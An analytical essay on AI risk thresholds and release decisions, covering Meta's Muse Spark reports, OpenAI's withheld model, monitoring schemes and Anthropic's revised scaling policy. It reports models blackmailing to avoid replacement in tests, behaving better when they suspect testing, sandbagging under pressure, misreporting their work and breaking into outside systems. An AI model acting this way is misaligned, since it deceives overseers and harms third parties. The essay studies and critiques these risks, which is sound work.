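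There is reason to expect fewer deaths as well as fewer injuries, since Waymo's software doesn't get drunk and is designed to obey speed limits. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced each human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation covered only situations in which people had failed, so it can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash in circumstances that a person would have handled easily.

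Waiting for proof about deaths would also lead to more deaths if the cars are safer, since people would go on driving in the meantime. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That argument requires some confidence that the cars are at least slightly safer, which the injury figures provide for Waymo's current service.

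The 271.3 million miles provide less evidence about the next version of the software, because they combine many releases and a new one could introduce a fault that none of the others had. If every release first had to drive 275 million miles without a death, Waymo could hardly release anything. Waymo therefore uses simulations, tests and a safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough before it goes on the road, and later checks that judgement against the crash record.

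## Testing against the band when harms must be forecast: Meta's release decisions

Waymo can check its judgement about new software against millions of miles of driving, but Meta has no comparable record for judging whether its AI models will help cause an epidemic or a crippling cyberattack. Meta therefore has to forecast such harms from tests before release and decide whether the forecast is good enough. In 2026 it did this for two versions of Muse Spark, the language model behind its Meta AI assistant, and published reports on them in April and July.

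### Three risk levels and one ceiling

Meta usually starts by testing a model without safeguards and giving it one of three risk levels. The levels depend on two phrases that Meta defines. A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is the essential controlling factor.

| Level | What Meta concludes about the model before safeguards | What Meta may do |
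|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario, in any plausible development or deployment setting | Deploy it |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy it only after showing that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting | Continue developing or deploy it only after showing that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |

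The line between moderate and high is therefore the upper limit of Meta's acceptable band, and every model must be below it. Meta defines this limit in words, without giving a probability for "material factor". Unlike a British employer in HSE's middle zone, Meta has no duty to keep reducing the risk once it is below the limit, although it may add precautions.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level and decide on release. Research and product teams review the assessment of residual risk, and the board has general oversight, but nobody outside Meta has to agree. After a preliminary assessment, Meta may give the model to a small share of users before a full release.

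Meta's rules are looser in one respect for critical-risk models than for high-risk ones. Meta promises to protect high-risk models from theft and tampering, but it promises this for critical-risk models only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", even though a thief could do more harm with a critical-risk model.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

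In the 2025 version of the framework, the main test for the two upper levels was whether a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. In the 2026 version, the test is whether it would substantially contribute to one. That is easier to meet, so more models should be rated high.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that the best freely downloadable model did roughly as well as Muse Spark on Meta's tests of the obstacles to a chemical or biological attack. An attacker could have used either model, so Muse Spark could hardly have been the essential controlling factor. Meta could have argued for a lower rating under the old test, but it rated the model high under the new one. The change therefore makes it harder for a company to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals.

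Meta softened the consequences at the same time. It changed the instruction for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta now flags more models but can release any of them if the safeguards are good enough. Release decisions therefore depend much more on tests of safeguards, which are harder to interpret than tests of ability. A model that fails a hacking test ten times probably lacks the skill, but a safeguard may fail against a new attack even after resisting ten others.

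### The screen for hacking ability

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with a quick screen of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a vulnerable machine or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge and no hints. If it solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, such as cryptography or web security, Meta rates it moderate or lower and need not run harder tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until Meta has finished the harder tests.

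The screen can clear a model but cannot convict it. A model that cannot break into one poorly defended machine is unlikely to take over a company's network, but one that can may still be a long way from doing so. Allowing ten attempts makes the screen more sensitive. If each attempt at a challenge had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

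so a model that usually failed could still trigger further testing. In practice, a model tends to solve some challenges easily and others never. The first Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of 40, on a single attempt and 79.0% within ten. If every attempt had had an independent 65.4% chance, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them.

The first Muse Spark scored 79.0% overall, so it must have exceeded 75% in at least one category and did not pass the screen. But it did poorly on the harder tests, completing none of ten simulated attacks on networks of several machines. Meta rated its cyber risk as moderate based on its ability, without relying on safeguards.

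The decision on Muse Spark 1.1 was closer. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reports that it scored 97.0% on Cybench within ten attempts. On a single attempt, it could trigger 59.0% of 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, up from 43.5% for its predecessor. It was much worse at turning a known flaw into a working attack, succeeding with 5 of 869 within two hours, whereas OpenAI reported 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the network simulations, it completed one of the ten attacks, once in twenty attempts. But it gained a foothold in six, up from three, and got further in four, up from none.

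One of Meta's examples of a high-risk result is a model that completes at least one realistic network attack within ten attempts without setting off any alarms. A single success in twenty attempts is on the border, since ten of those attempts chosen at random would include the success half the time. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the high risk level and treated the model as high-risk. This was sensible for a borderline result, because an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than a missing one.

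The evidence on fraud is weaker. In July, Meta assessed its scam scenario only by testing whether the model could talk a sceptical simulated victim into a step such as clicking a link. Meta concedes that this skill isn't the main limit on the scale of fraud today, so a low score doesn't rule out the scenario.

### A limit for biological misuse

When a model's risk is high before safeguards, Meta needs a way to test whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework gives one illustrative standard for biological weapons, based on BioTIER, a set of 501 requests on dangerous biological topics from the research group SecureBio. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against each of the standard tricks testers use to get around refusals.

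A model could meet this limit and still give unsafe answers to 100 of the 501 requests, or to 300 with the help of one trick. Suppose that somebody needed ten separate answers and that each attempt had an independent 60% chance of producing an unsafe one. They would get six of the ten on average at the first try. With three tries at each, they would get more than nine:

10 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 9.4

Refusals this unreliable seem unlikely to reduce a high risk to a moderate one. xAI's limit of 1 unsafe answer in 20 is a quarter of Meta's figure for ordinary conditions, though it applies to a different set of requests.

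Meta could reply that refusals are only one layer of protection. It also monitors how people use the model over long periods and tries to deter persistent misuse. Someone who has to make thirty attempts could be noticed at any of them. This monitoring and deterrence may well be the most important part of the defence, but Meta doesn't publish the details, in case they help attackers, so outsiders can't tell how often it works.

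Even if many unsafe answers would be of little use to an attacker, that can't explain why the risk falls from high to moderate once Meta adds safeguards. BioTIER covers some research techniques with legitimate purposes, and an attacker would also need materials and practical skill, but both were already true when Meta judged that the unprotected model could be a material factor in an attack.

Meta's best reply is that the figures are a minimum, that it may raise them for more dangerous models, and that its own models do far better. The first Muse Spark, tested inside Meta AI, refused 98.0% of the BioTIER requests, and between about 93% and 99% under each of five tricks. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7%, and 96.8% under attack. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested through their developers' APIs without any tricks, refused 69.2% and 57.7%, so neither would have met Meta's 80% minimum.

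These results support the rating much better than the limit does. But the limit still matters, because it indicates what Meta would accept from a later model. The refusal rate under attack could fall from 97% to 40% and still meet the limit. Both Muse Spark reports omit the 40% figure when describing the criterion for attacks and require only "substantial" refusal. Meta could publish a higher minimum, say 90%, which its current results already meet and which would help reveal a later decline.

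### How hard the attacks were

How often a model refuses requests under attack depends on the attacker. Meta tested refusals of biological requests by applying the same fixed tricks to every request. In the July results, the three rival models refused slightly more often with these tricks than without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate, for example, rose from 57.7% to 65.0%. The tricks apparently made some requests look more suspicious, so they are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

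A determined attacker would read each refusal and try something else. In April, Meta said it planned to investigate attacks of this kind for biology and chemistry. Such attacks have worked in Meta's tests in other areas. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got the first Muse Spark, tested without Meta AI's extra filters, to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time. For Muse Spark 1.1 with its filters, adaptive attackers succeeded on 1.2% of one set of cyberattack requests with a single message and on 6.9% with up to ten turns.

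Sampling error is a smaller problem than using the wrong kind of attack, which no number of additional requests would fix. By the 3/*n* rule, even if none of 501 requests produced an unsafe answer, the true rate could still be about 6 per 1,000 similar requests.

### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

The table shows the ratings that Meta gave each model.

| Area | Muse Spark, before | Muse Spark, after | Muse Spark 1.1, before | Muse Spark 1.1, after |
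|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Possibly high, so treated as high | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Part of the difference between the models comes from how Meta released them. The first ran only inside Meta AI. Meta also offers Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who can connect it to their own tools and write their own instructions for it. Meta based its assessment on this wider release because it considered developer access riskier. As with Cohere's models, the risk depends on the setting as well as the model's ability.

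Meta's framework sets a minimum refusal rate for biology but not for cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, Meta requires the model to refuse dangerous requests "consistently" and then judges whether the remaining risk is moderate. Muse Spark 1.1 did well compared with its rivals. Adaptive attackers got at least one forbidden answer within three tries on 3.9% of 254 requests for help with serious attacks. But the safeguards also made the model refuse harmless cybersecurity questions more often than any of the three rivals did, which hinders people who defend networks.

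The published figures don't show whether 3.9% is low enough. Meta may have estimated how many people would try and how many it would catch, but it has published only the refusal rates and the conclusion.

### A limit that one model barely met

Meta also sets example limits on model behaviour in its assessment of loss of control. One limit uses a test called Agentic Misalignment, in which the model handles email for a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it or change its goals. The model can prevent this only by harmful means, such as blackmail. Meta would accept harmful behaviour in up to 50% of cases.

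The first Muse Spark behaved harmfully in 47.7% of cases. The margin of error was nearly five percentage points, so the true rate could have been above the 50% limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of zero. Meta published the framework on 7 April 2026 and the model's results three weeks later. The documents don't show whether Meta chose the limit before or after seeing how Muse Spark behaved.

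Meta's limit is difficult to defend as a sign of acceptable risk, whatever else Meta takes into account, because it lets a model choose blackmail or worse in almost half of the test cases. Some reasonable points do count in Meta's favour. The limit applies only to models that reach certain levels of ability, such as reliably completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, and Meta judged that the first Muse Spark lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Meta AI also couldn't act on its own as the model in the test can. And the test gives the model no ethical way to protect itself, unlike most real situations.

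A second limit, on honesty, uses the MASK test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. Meta requires the model to stay consistent in at least 40% of cases. Muse Spark scored 89.1% and its successor 95.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the lowest score in the July comparison, at 40.5%, but would also have passed.

Muse Spark 1.1 also did much better on the blackmail test, with a harmful rate of only 1.1%. This improvement matters because the newer model could act as an agent and had just crossed one of the ability levels. That level was set at solving half of a group of hard programming tasks at least once, and the model solved 24 of 42. The 1.1% may not reflect how the model would behave in real use, because it often suspected it was being tested.

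### Models that recognise a test

To find out how often this happens, Meta had another AI model read Muse Spark's written reasoning and flag any suspicion that it was being tested. That model flagged 75% of Muse Spark 1.1's 2,051 runs of the blackmail test. Muse Spark 1.1 behaved harmfully in 0.3% of the flagged runs and 4.1% of the others.

The overall rate of 1.1% therefore comes mostly from runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. If it behaved in real use as it did in the other runs, the rate would be almost four times as high, though still far below Meta's limit. This estimate is rough because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and because the model may have recognised a test in some of the other runs without writing that down.

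The problem was already evident in April. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that the first Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. The model sometimes named Apollo and said it was behaving well because it was being tested. Meta then checked 20 of its own behaviour tests and found that recognising the test made a statistically significant difference to the results of three. None of the three affected the decision to release.

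Suspicion appeared in 18% or 20% of samples from public tests but only 1% or 2% of samples from internal ones, depending on which of the report's two sets of figures is used. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the internal tests may have been more realistic. Either explanation is a reason to keep some tests secret. Meta also withholds certain tests from the staff who train its models, so that they can't tune a model to pass them.

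Small mistakes in a test can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In an early version of one test for coding agents, about 30% of runs showed signs that the model recognized the test, because a software bug had inserted a stray command into the instructions. After Meta fixed the bug, Muse Spark 1.1 expressed suspicion in only 6 of 321 runs.

The most worrying possibility for the release decision is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that it looks safer than it is. Meta found that when Muse Spark 1.1 was told to do this, its accuracy on chemistry and biology questions dropped by more than 30 percentage points, but an automated monitor usually caught the sandbagging. Meta then told the model that its future depended on the results, without asking it to underperform. Under the strongest pressure, the model reasoned about strategy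 in 30% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. In the ordinary tests of dangerous abilities, it showed awareness of being tested only about 2% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that the ability scores are accurate for now. It is stronger than the evidence on behaviour, because a model has to hide knowledge to fake a low ability score but only has to behave well while someone is watching to fake good behaviour. Meta acknowledged in April that a sophisticated enough model could make the whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

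### The breach during outside testing

On 5 August 2026, less than a month after Meta published its July report, The Information reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test and changed some of them. Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the break-in to an error in setting up the *sandbox*, the closed environment in which the test should have taken place. The error gave the model access to the public internet. Meta was working with Irregular, an outside testing firm that also built two of the cyber test sets in the July report.

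Meta said that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). It attributed the incident to its partner's mistake (Moon, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, 2026). Irregular said that the model had not escaped from the sandbox or done anything sophisticated. It said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests.

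There is a good case that the breach doesn't contradict Meta's rating of moderate or lower, which applied to the model as Meta planned to release it, with filters, refusals and monitoring. Meta tests hacking ability on a version not trained to refuse, and an outside tester may have done the same, although the published accounts don't specify the version. Meta had already said that it couldn't rule out a high risk from a model without safeguards, and one would expect a break-in from such a model. There are also no reports of the casualties or large financial losses that Meta's cyber outcomes require.

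However, Meta's framework also covers development, which it defines to include evaluating a model. A moderate rating is supposed to hold across plausible development settings too. A badly configured sandbox is clearly plausible, since it had happened to Anthropic as well. Meta also writes that a loss of control could be about as likely with a model that only its own staff use as with one it has released. An assessment centred on the product that developers would buy was therefore too narrow by the framework's own definitions.

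The breach also raises doubts about how well the tests predict real harm. Muse Spark 1.1 almost never completed a simulated network attack, but it got into a real company using methods that Irregular considered simple. Real companies can be easier to attack than a test network that experts designed to be difficult, so a low score on a hard simulation is weak evidence that a model is harmless to the many poorly defended organisations.

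No entry on Meta's lists clearly covers what happened. The closest is loss of containment, but Meta describes this as an AI system bypassing the limits around it. Here a person mistakenly left an opening and a capable model used it. Howell's point that nobody can list every harm in advance applies to testing models as well as using them.

The incident is weak evidence against the rating of the released product and much stronger evidence that the assessment was incomplete. The date of the test could change this conclusion, but none of these reports gives it. In April, Meta said that its future reports would include relevant incidents during development, so if it knew about the breach by 9 July, it should have included the incident in that day's report.

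### What a safety case would add

Meta's reports contain many test results and a conclusion, but little reasoning to connect them. A safety case would supply that reasoning. It starts with the claim that a particular use is safe enough, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each, so readers can see which claim is weakest. The table sketches such a case for biological and chemical misuse of Muse Spark 1.1 using evidence that Meta has published, though the division into claims is not Meta's.

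| Claim | Published evidence | What a safety case would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses nearly all dangerous requests | 97.7% refusal on BioTIER and 99.8% on Meta's chemical test | Whether the few answers that got through were among the most dangerous |
| Skilled attackers cannot easily get round the refusals | 96.8% refusal on BioTIER under fixed tricks | Tests with attackers who adapt |
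| Meta notices and stops people who keep trying | A general description of monitoring | A measured detection rate |
| Nobody can steal the model and remove its safeguards | A general description of security | Results of attempts to break in |
| Whatever still gets through would not be a material factor in an attack | Meta's overall judgement | An argument or estimate that others can question |

Setting out the claims also shows which ones back each other up. Suppose that refusals stop 97% of dangerous requests and that monitoring catches 80% of the people behind the rest in time. If the two work independently, only 0.6% get through (0.03 × 0.20). Excellent monitoring might therefore make poor refusals tolerable, which may be Meta's actual reason for accepting 40% under attack. But a thief who ran a stolen copy of the model on other computers would avoid both safeguards, so the security claim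 has no backup and needs particularly good evidence.

Safety cases also have weaknesses. A company that has already decided to release a model can arrange its evidence to support that decision, and a neatly structured argument can look complete even when it omits an important path to harm. A safety case for Muse Spark 1.1 might well have left out a misconfigured sandbox at a testing firm. Safety cases work best when the reader is independent, can see the confidential evidence on monitoring and security, and has the power to reject the argument. Showing that evidence to a regulator in private would answer Meta's concern about helping attackers.

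Meta plans to use safety cases only for loss of control. If further tests showed that a model could substantially contribute to a loss-of-control scenario, a safety case would help Meta decide whether the risk was high or critical. Neither version of Muse Spark has reached that point. Both were high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, so those risks are where Meta most needs to publish an argument that outsiders can check.

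## Releasing, monitoring and revising the limits

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the system can be released, and somebody has to keep checking that the decision was right. The people who know the system best are often the ones who most want to launch it. Limits also need revising as systems change, and each revision gives a company a chance to relax a limit just as it becomes expensive to follow.

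### Who may approve a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. Similarly, two executives make the decision at Meta.

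Firms under commercial pressure can easily ignore safety advice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Under a stronger arrangement, the head of the product and a risk officer who reports to the board would both have to agree to a release. However, a risk officer who gets blamed for accidents but never for delays will probably refuse too often. The chief executive could therefore have the right to appeal a refusal to the board, in writing and before the launch.

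Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch should set the limit before testing begins and record the date. If the product team wants a looser limit after seeing the results, it should have to persuade the board, and the new limit should apply only to later products. A dated record would show, for example, whether Meta chose its limit for the blackmail test before or after seeing Muse Spark's results.

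Most releases don't need this much ceremony, and NVIDIA sensibly saves its committee's time for the highest-rated products.

### The record and the four possible decisions

The record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision a year later. For the hypothetical support assistant, with its ceiling of 5 harms a month and floor of 0.5, the record might look like this:

| Entry | For the support assistant |
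|---|---|
| Use | Answering customers' questions in up to 1,000,000 conversations a month, with no power to change accounts |
| Version | The model, its instructions and both filters, each with a version number |
| Limit | The ceiling and floor, who set them and when |
| Evidence | Estimated harms before and after safeguards, with margins of error |
| Safeguards | Two filters, and staff checks on conversations about chemicals and medicines |
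| Disagreement | Any objection from a tester or adviser, in that person's own words |
| Decision | Who approved the release, on what conditions, and what would reopen the assessment |

A company with several frameworks also has to record which one it applied. OpenAI has two, one for its legal duties and one for its own approach to severe risks, and they may define catastrophic risk differently.

The approver can accept the system, restrict its use, require more safeguards or refuse it. A restriction and a safeguard can have the same effect on harm but differ in what the company pays and what customers lose. Instead of paying staff £5,000 a month to check the assistant's conversations about chemicals and medicines, the company could block the assistant from answering questions on those subjects. Blocking would prevent the same harms and cost almost nothing to run, but 10,000 customers a month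 would get no answer, and some might find worse advice elsewhere. Both methods depend on software that recognises these conversations, so neither protects a customer whose question the software misses.

Refusal is the right decision if no combination of measures brings the risk under the ceiling, or if there is too little evidence to tell. Suppose the company had tested the assistant in only 10,000 conversations and found no harm. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 harms a month at full traffic, sixty times the ceiling. To show that the rate is below 5 per million, the company would need 600,000 conversations with no harm.

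### Starting with a few customers

The company can collect much of this evidence by releasing the assistant gradually. After 10,000 test conversations without harm, it could open the assistant to 1% of its customers, who have 10,000 conversations a month. Even at the highest plausible rate of harm, the assistant would cause an average of three harms in the first month, which is under the ceiling.

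If the month passes without harm, the company has 20,000 harm-free conversations and can allow another 20,000 the next month, with the same upper bound of three harms. It can keep doubling the traffic this way and serve all its customers in the eighth month. If a harm occurs, the upper bound rises and the company has to slow down.

A gradual release schedule works only if the company hears about the harms and the early customers resemble the later ones. It is also unsuitable for catastrophic risks, because it only limits how many people can misuse a model, and one person might be enough to start an epidemic.

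### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. In *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and authorization, or for how it told users about its work. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was also more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) adds that it was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

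The public knows which kinds of behaviour fell short, but Jain's statement includes no score or threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of the tests OpenAI probably used. The card covers whether the earlier model respected warnings and whether it misled users about its code or a broken search tool. It would still be hard to work out how many failures OpenAI was willing to accept from GPT-6.1.

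Outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.1 missed a fixed limit or was just worse than GPT-6. If OpenAI compares each model only with the last, releasing one deceptive model makes it easier for the next to pass. The standard seems to be separate from OpenAI's capability thresholds, since the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tracked capabilities as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

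The refusal is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, even just before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so it went without a new top model for perhaps only six weeks longer than planned. OpenAI might decide differently if a refusal meant a year's delay.

When a company withholds a model from customers, its own staff can still use it. OpenAI's test models gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI then suspended tool-use training for its most capable models. A company therefore needs to make decisions like those about release before it trains a model further and before its staff start using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes closed test environments during research,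 close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

### What to count after release

Good safeguards make harm too rare to be informative. With its safeguards, the support assistant harms one customer every four months on average, so the company might not notice for years if the rate doubled. The company can learn much more by counting the harmful answers that its safeguards stop. The table shows monthly averages for the assistant in normal conditions and after two different faults.

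| | Normal | The model gives twice as many harmful answers | The first filter starts missing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers produced | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Stopped by the first filter | 18 | 36 | 10 |
| Stopped by the second filter | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stopped by staff | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Reach customers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

When the model gets worse, the first filter stops twice as many answers, and the company can see this within a month. When the first filter gets worse, five times as many harmful answers reach customers, but the total number stopped by both filters hardly changes (18.75 instead of 19.75). A company that tracked only the total would miss this problem, but it could detect it by also tracking the second filter, which stops five times as many answers as before.

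Suppose the company investigates whenever the second filter stops four or more answers in a month. If these answers arrive at random, there will be a false alarm about once every four years. If the first filter starts missing half of the harmful answers, the company has a 73% chance of finding out in the first month.

This works only for harms that at least one safeguard detects. If they all miss some kind of bad advice, the counts will look normal until a customer complains, and customers don't always know that bad advice caused their injury. The company can check the filters by feeding them a few hundred known harmful answers each month. It also needs an easy way for customers and staff to report harms that nobody thought to test for.

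When AI agents work for hours without a person, judging each action separately can miss a problem that only a longer sequence reveals. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows the whole course of an agent's work for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and that can pause the work and alert the user. Before redeploying the system, OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying earlier internal sessions. Past failures make good test cases because they are known to be possible, but a monitor that catches all of them may still miss a new one.

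Companies can also learn from each other's incidents if they hear about them. In October 2026, a White House task force told AI developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A developer that counts its incidents honestly may appear less safe than one that barely looks for them, so a rising count is a reason to investigate before drawing conclusions about safety.

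### When to reopen the assessment

A company should decide at release what will trigger a review of its limits, because it will be reluctant to set these triggers once customers depend on the product. For the support assistant, reasonable triggers would be four stops by the second filter in a month, traffic above 1,000,000 conversations, any new version of the model or filters, and any serious injury. The company might also set a date for a review even if none of these happens.

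New evidence about capability can also be a trigger. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards before releasing the model two days later. Tools matter because a model that was safe in a chat window may be dangerous once someone connects it to other software.

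A new use needs a new assessment even if the software stays the same. Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses the support assistant for 100,000 conversations a month, a tenth of the original traffic, and 60,000 of them concern medicines. In the original use, 10,000 such conversations produced 0.75 harms that got past both filters. If the filters work equally well for the pharmacy, the average there will be

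60,000 × 0.75 / 10,000 = 4.5 harms a month

The original company had only one such harm a month before adding staff checks. The pharmacy's risk per conversation is 45 times as high. The staff checks would also cost the pharmacy £30,000 a month instead of £5,000. A manager who saw only that the assistant had passed its assessment elsewhere would not know about these differences.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

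Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the best-documented case of a company revising its own limits. The first version, from September 2023, was based on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards. If those safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. The policy called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about the models that would need them.

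*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception to the promise grew. At first, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

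| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safeguards tied to capability levels, and a pause if they are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three, and a wider exception |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
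| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; risk reports, a roadmap and recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside review for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

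Another version took effect on 8 July 2026.

Some of the early changes loosened rules that had begun to cause difficulty. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and the new version of its policy doubled the time allowed. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, and the three-day delay probably harmed nobody. In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed what ASL-3 security had to protect against, which it called a minor revision.

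### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

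Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, and several governments began to require them, but Anthropic thought US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels also looked unattainable for one company alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

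Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued for it in a blog post. Williams and Freund summarise the company's main argument as a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

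The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, and will try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. The policy now only recommends that the industry have strong protection against theft by governments and, at certain thresholds, give a "strong argument" that a model does not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

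Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk. Each report must explain how the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, estimate the overall risk and give reasons for continuing. If those reasons depend partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. This approval requirement is a useful check on the "risk creep" that comparisons with rivals can cause.

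The roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not promise to meet. By April 2026, it had met two of them by completing an internal report on data retention and launching some ambitious security research projects. The second is an easy goal, since it doesn't require the projects to achieve anything. A more demanding goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them.

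Anthropic has moved from fixed safeguards towards assessing risk directly, but it has not set a ceiling above which it must stop. New York City's hiring law also lacks such a ceiling. Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high for the industry as a whole and continue anyway, though the report would still give governments better information.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

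Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe its promise was binding and then dropped it. Anthropic can answer that the policy always allowed exceptions, that it never claimed the policy was final, and that it changed the policy openly without lowering any existing safeguard. Karnofsky calls the move away from *implied* commitments to pause the biggest change in version 3.0. But Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct the impression this gave.

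The exception is a weaker defence than it looks. To use it, Anthropic would have had to point to a competitor that was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it had said it would then press the US government to act. It chose to rewrite the policy instead. A promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it saw that situation approaching. There is no evidence that Anthropic released a model that the old policy would have stopped, but the charge that it went back on its word still seems largely fair.

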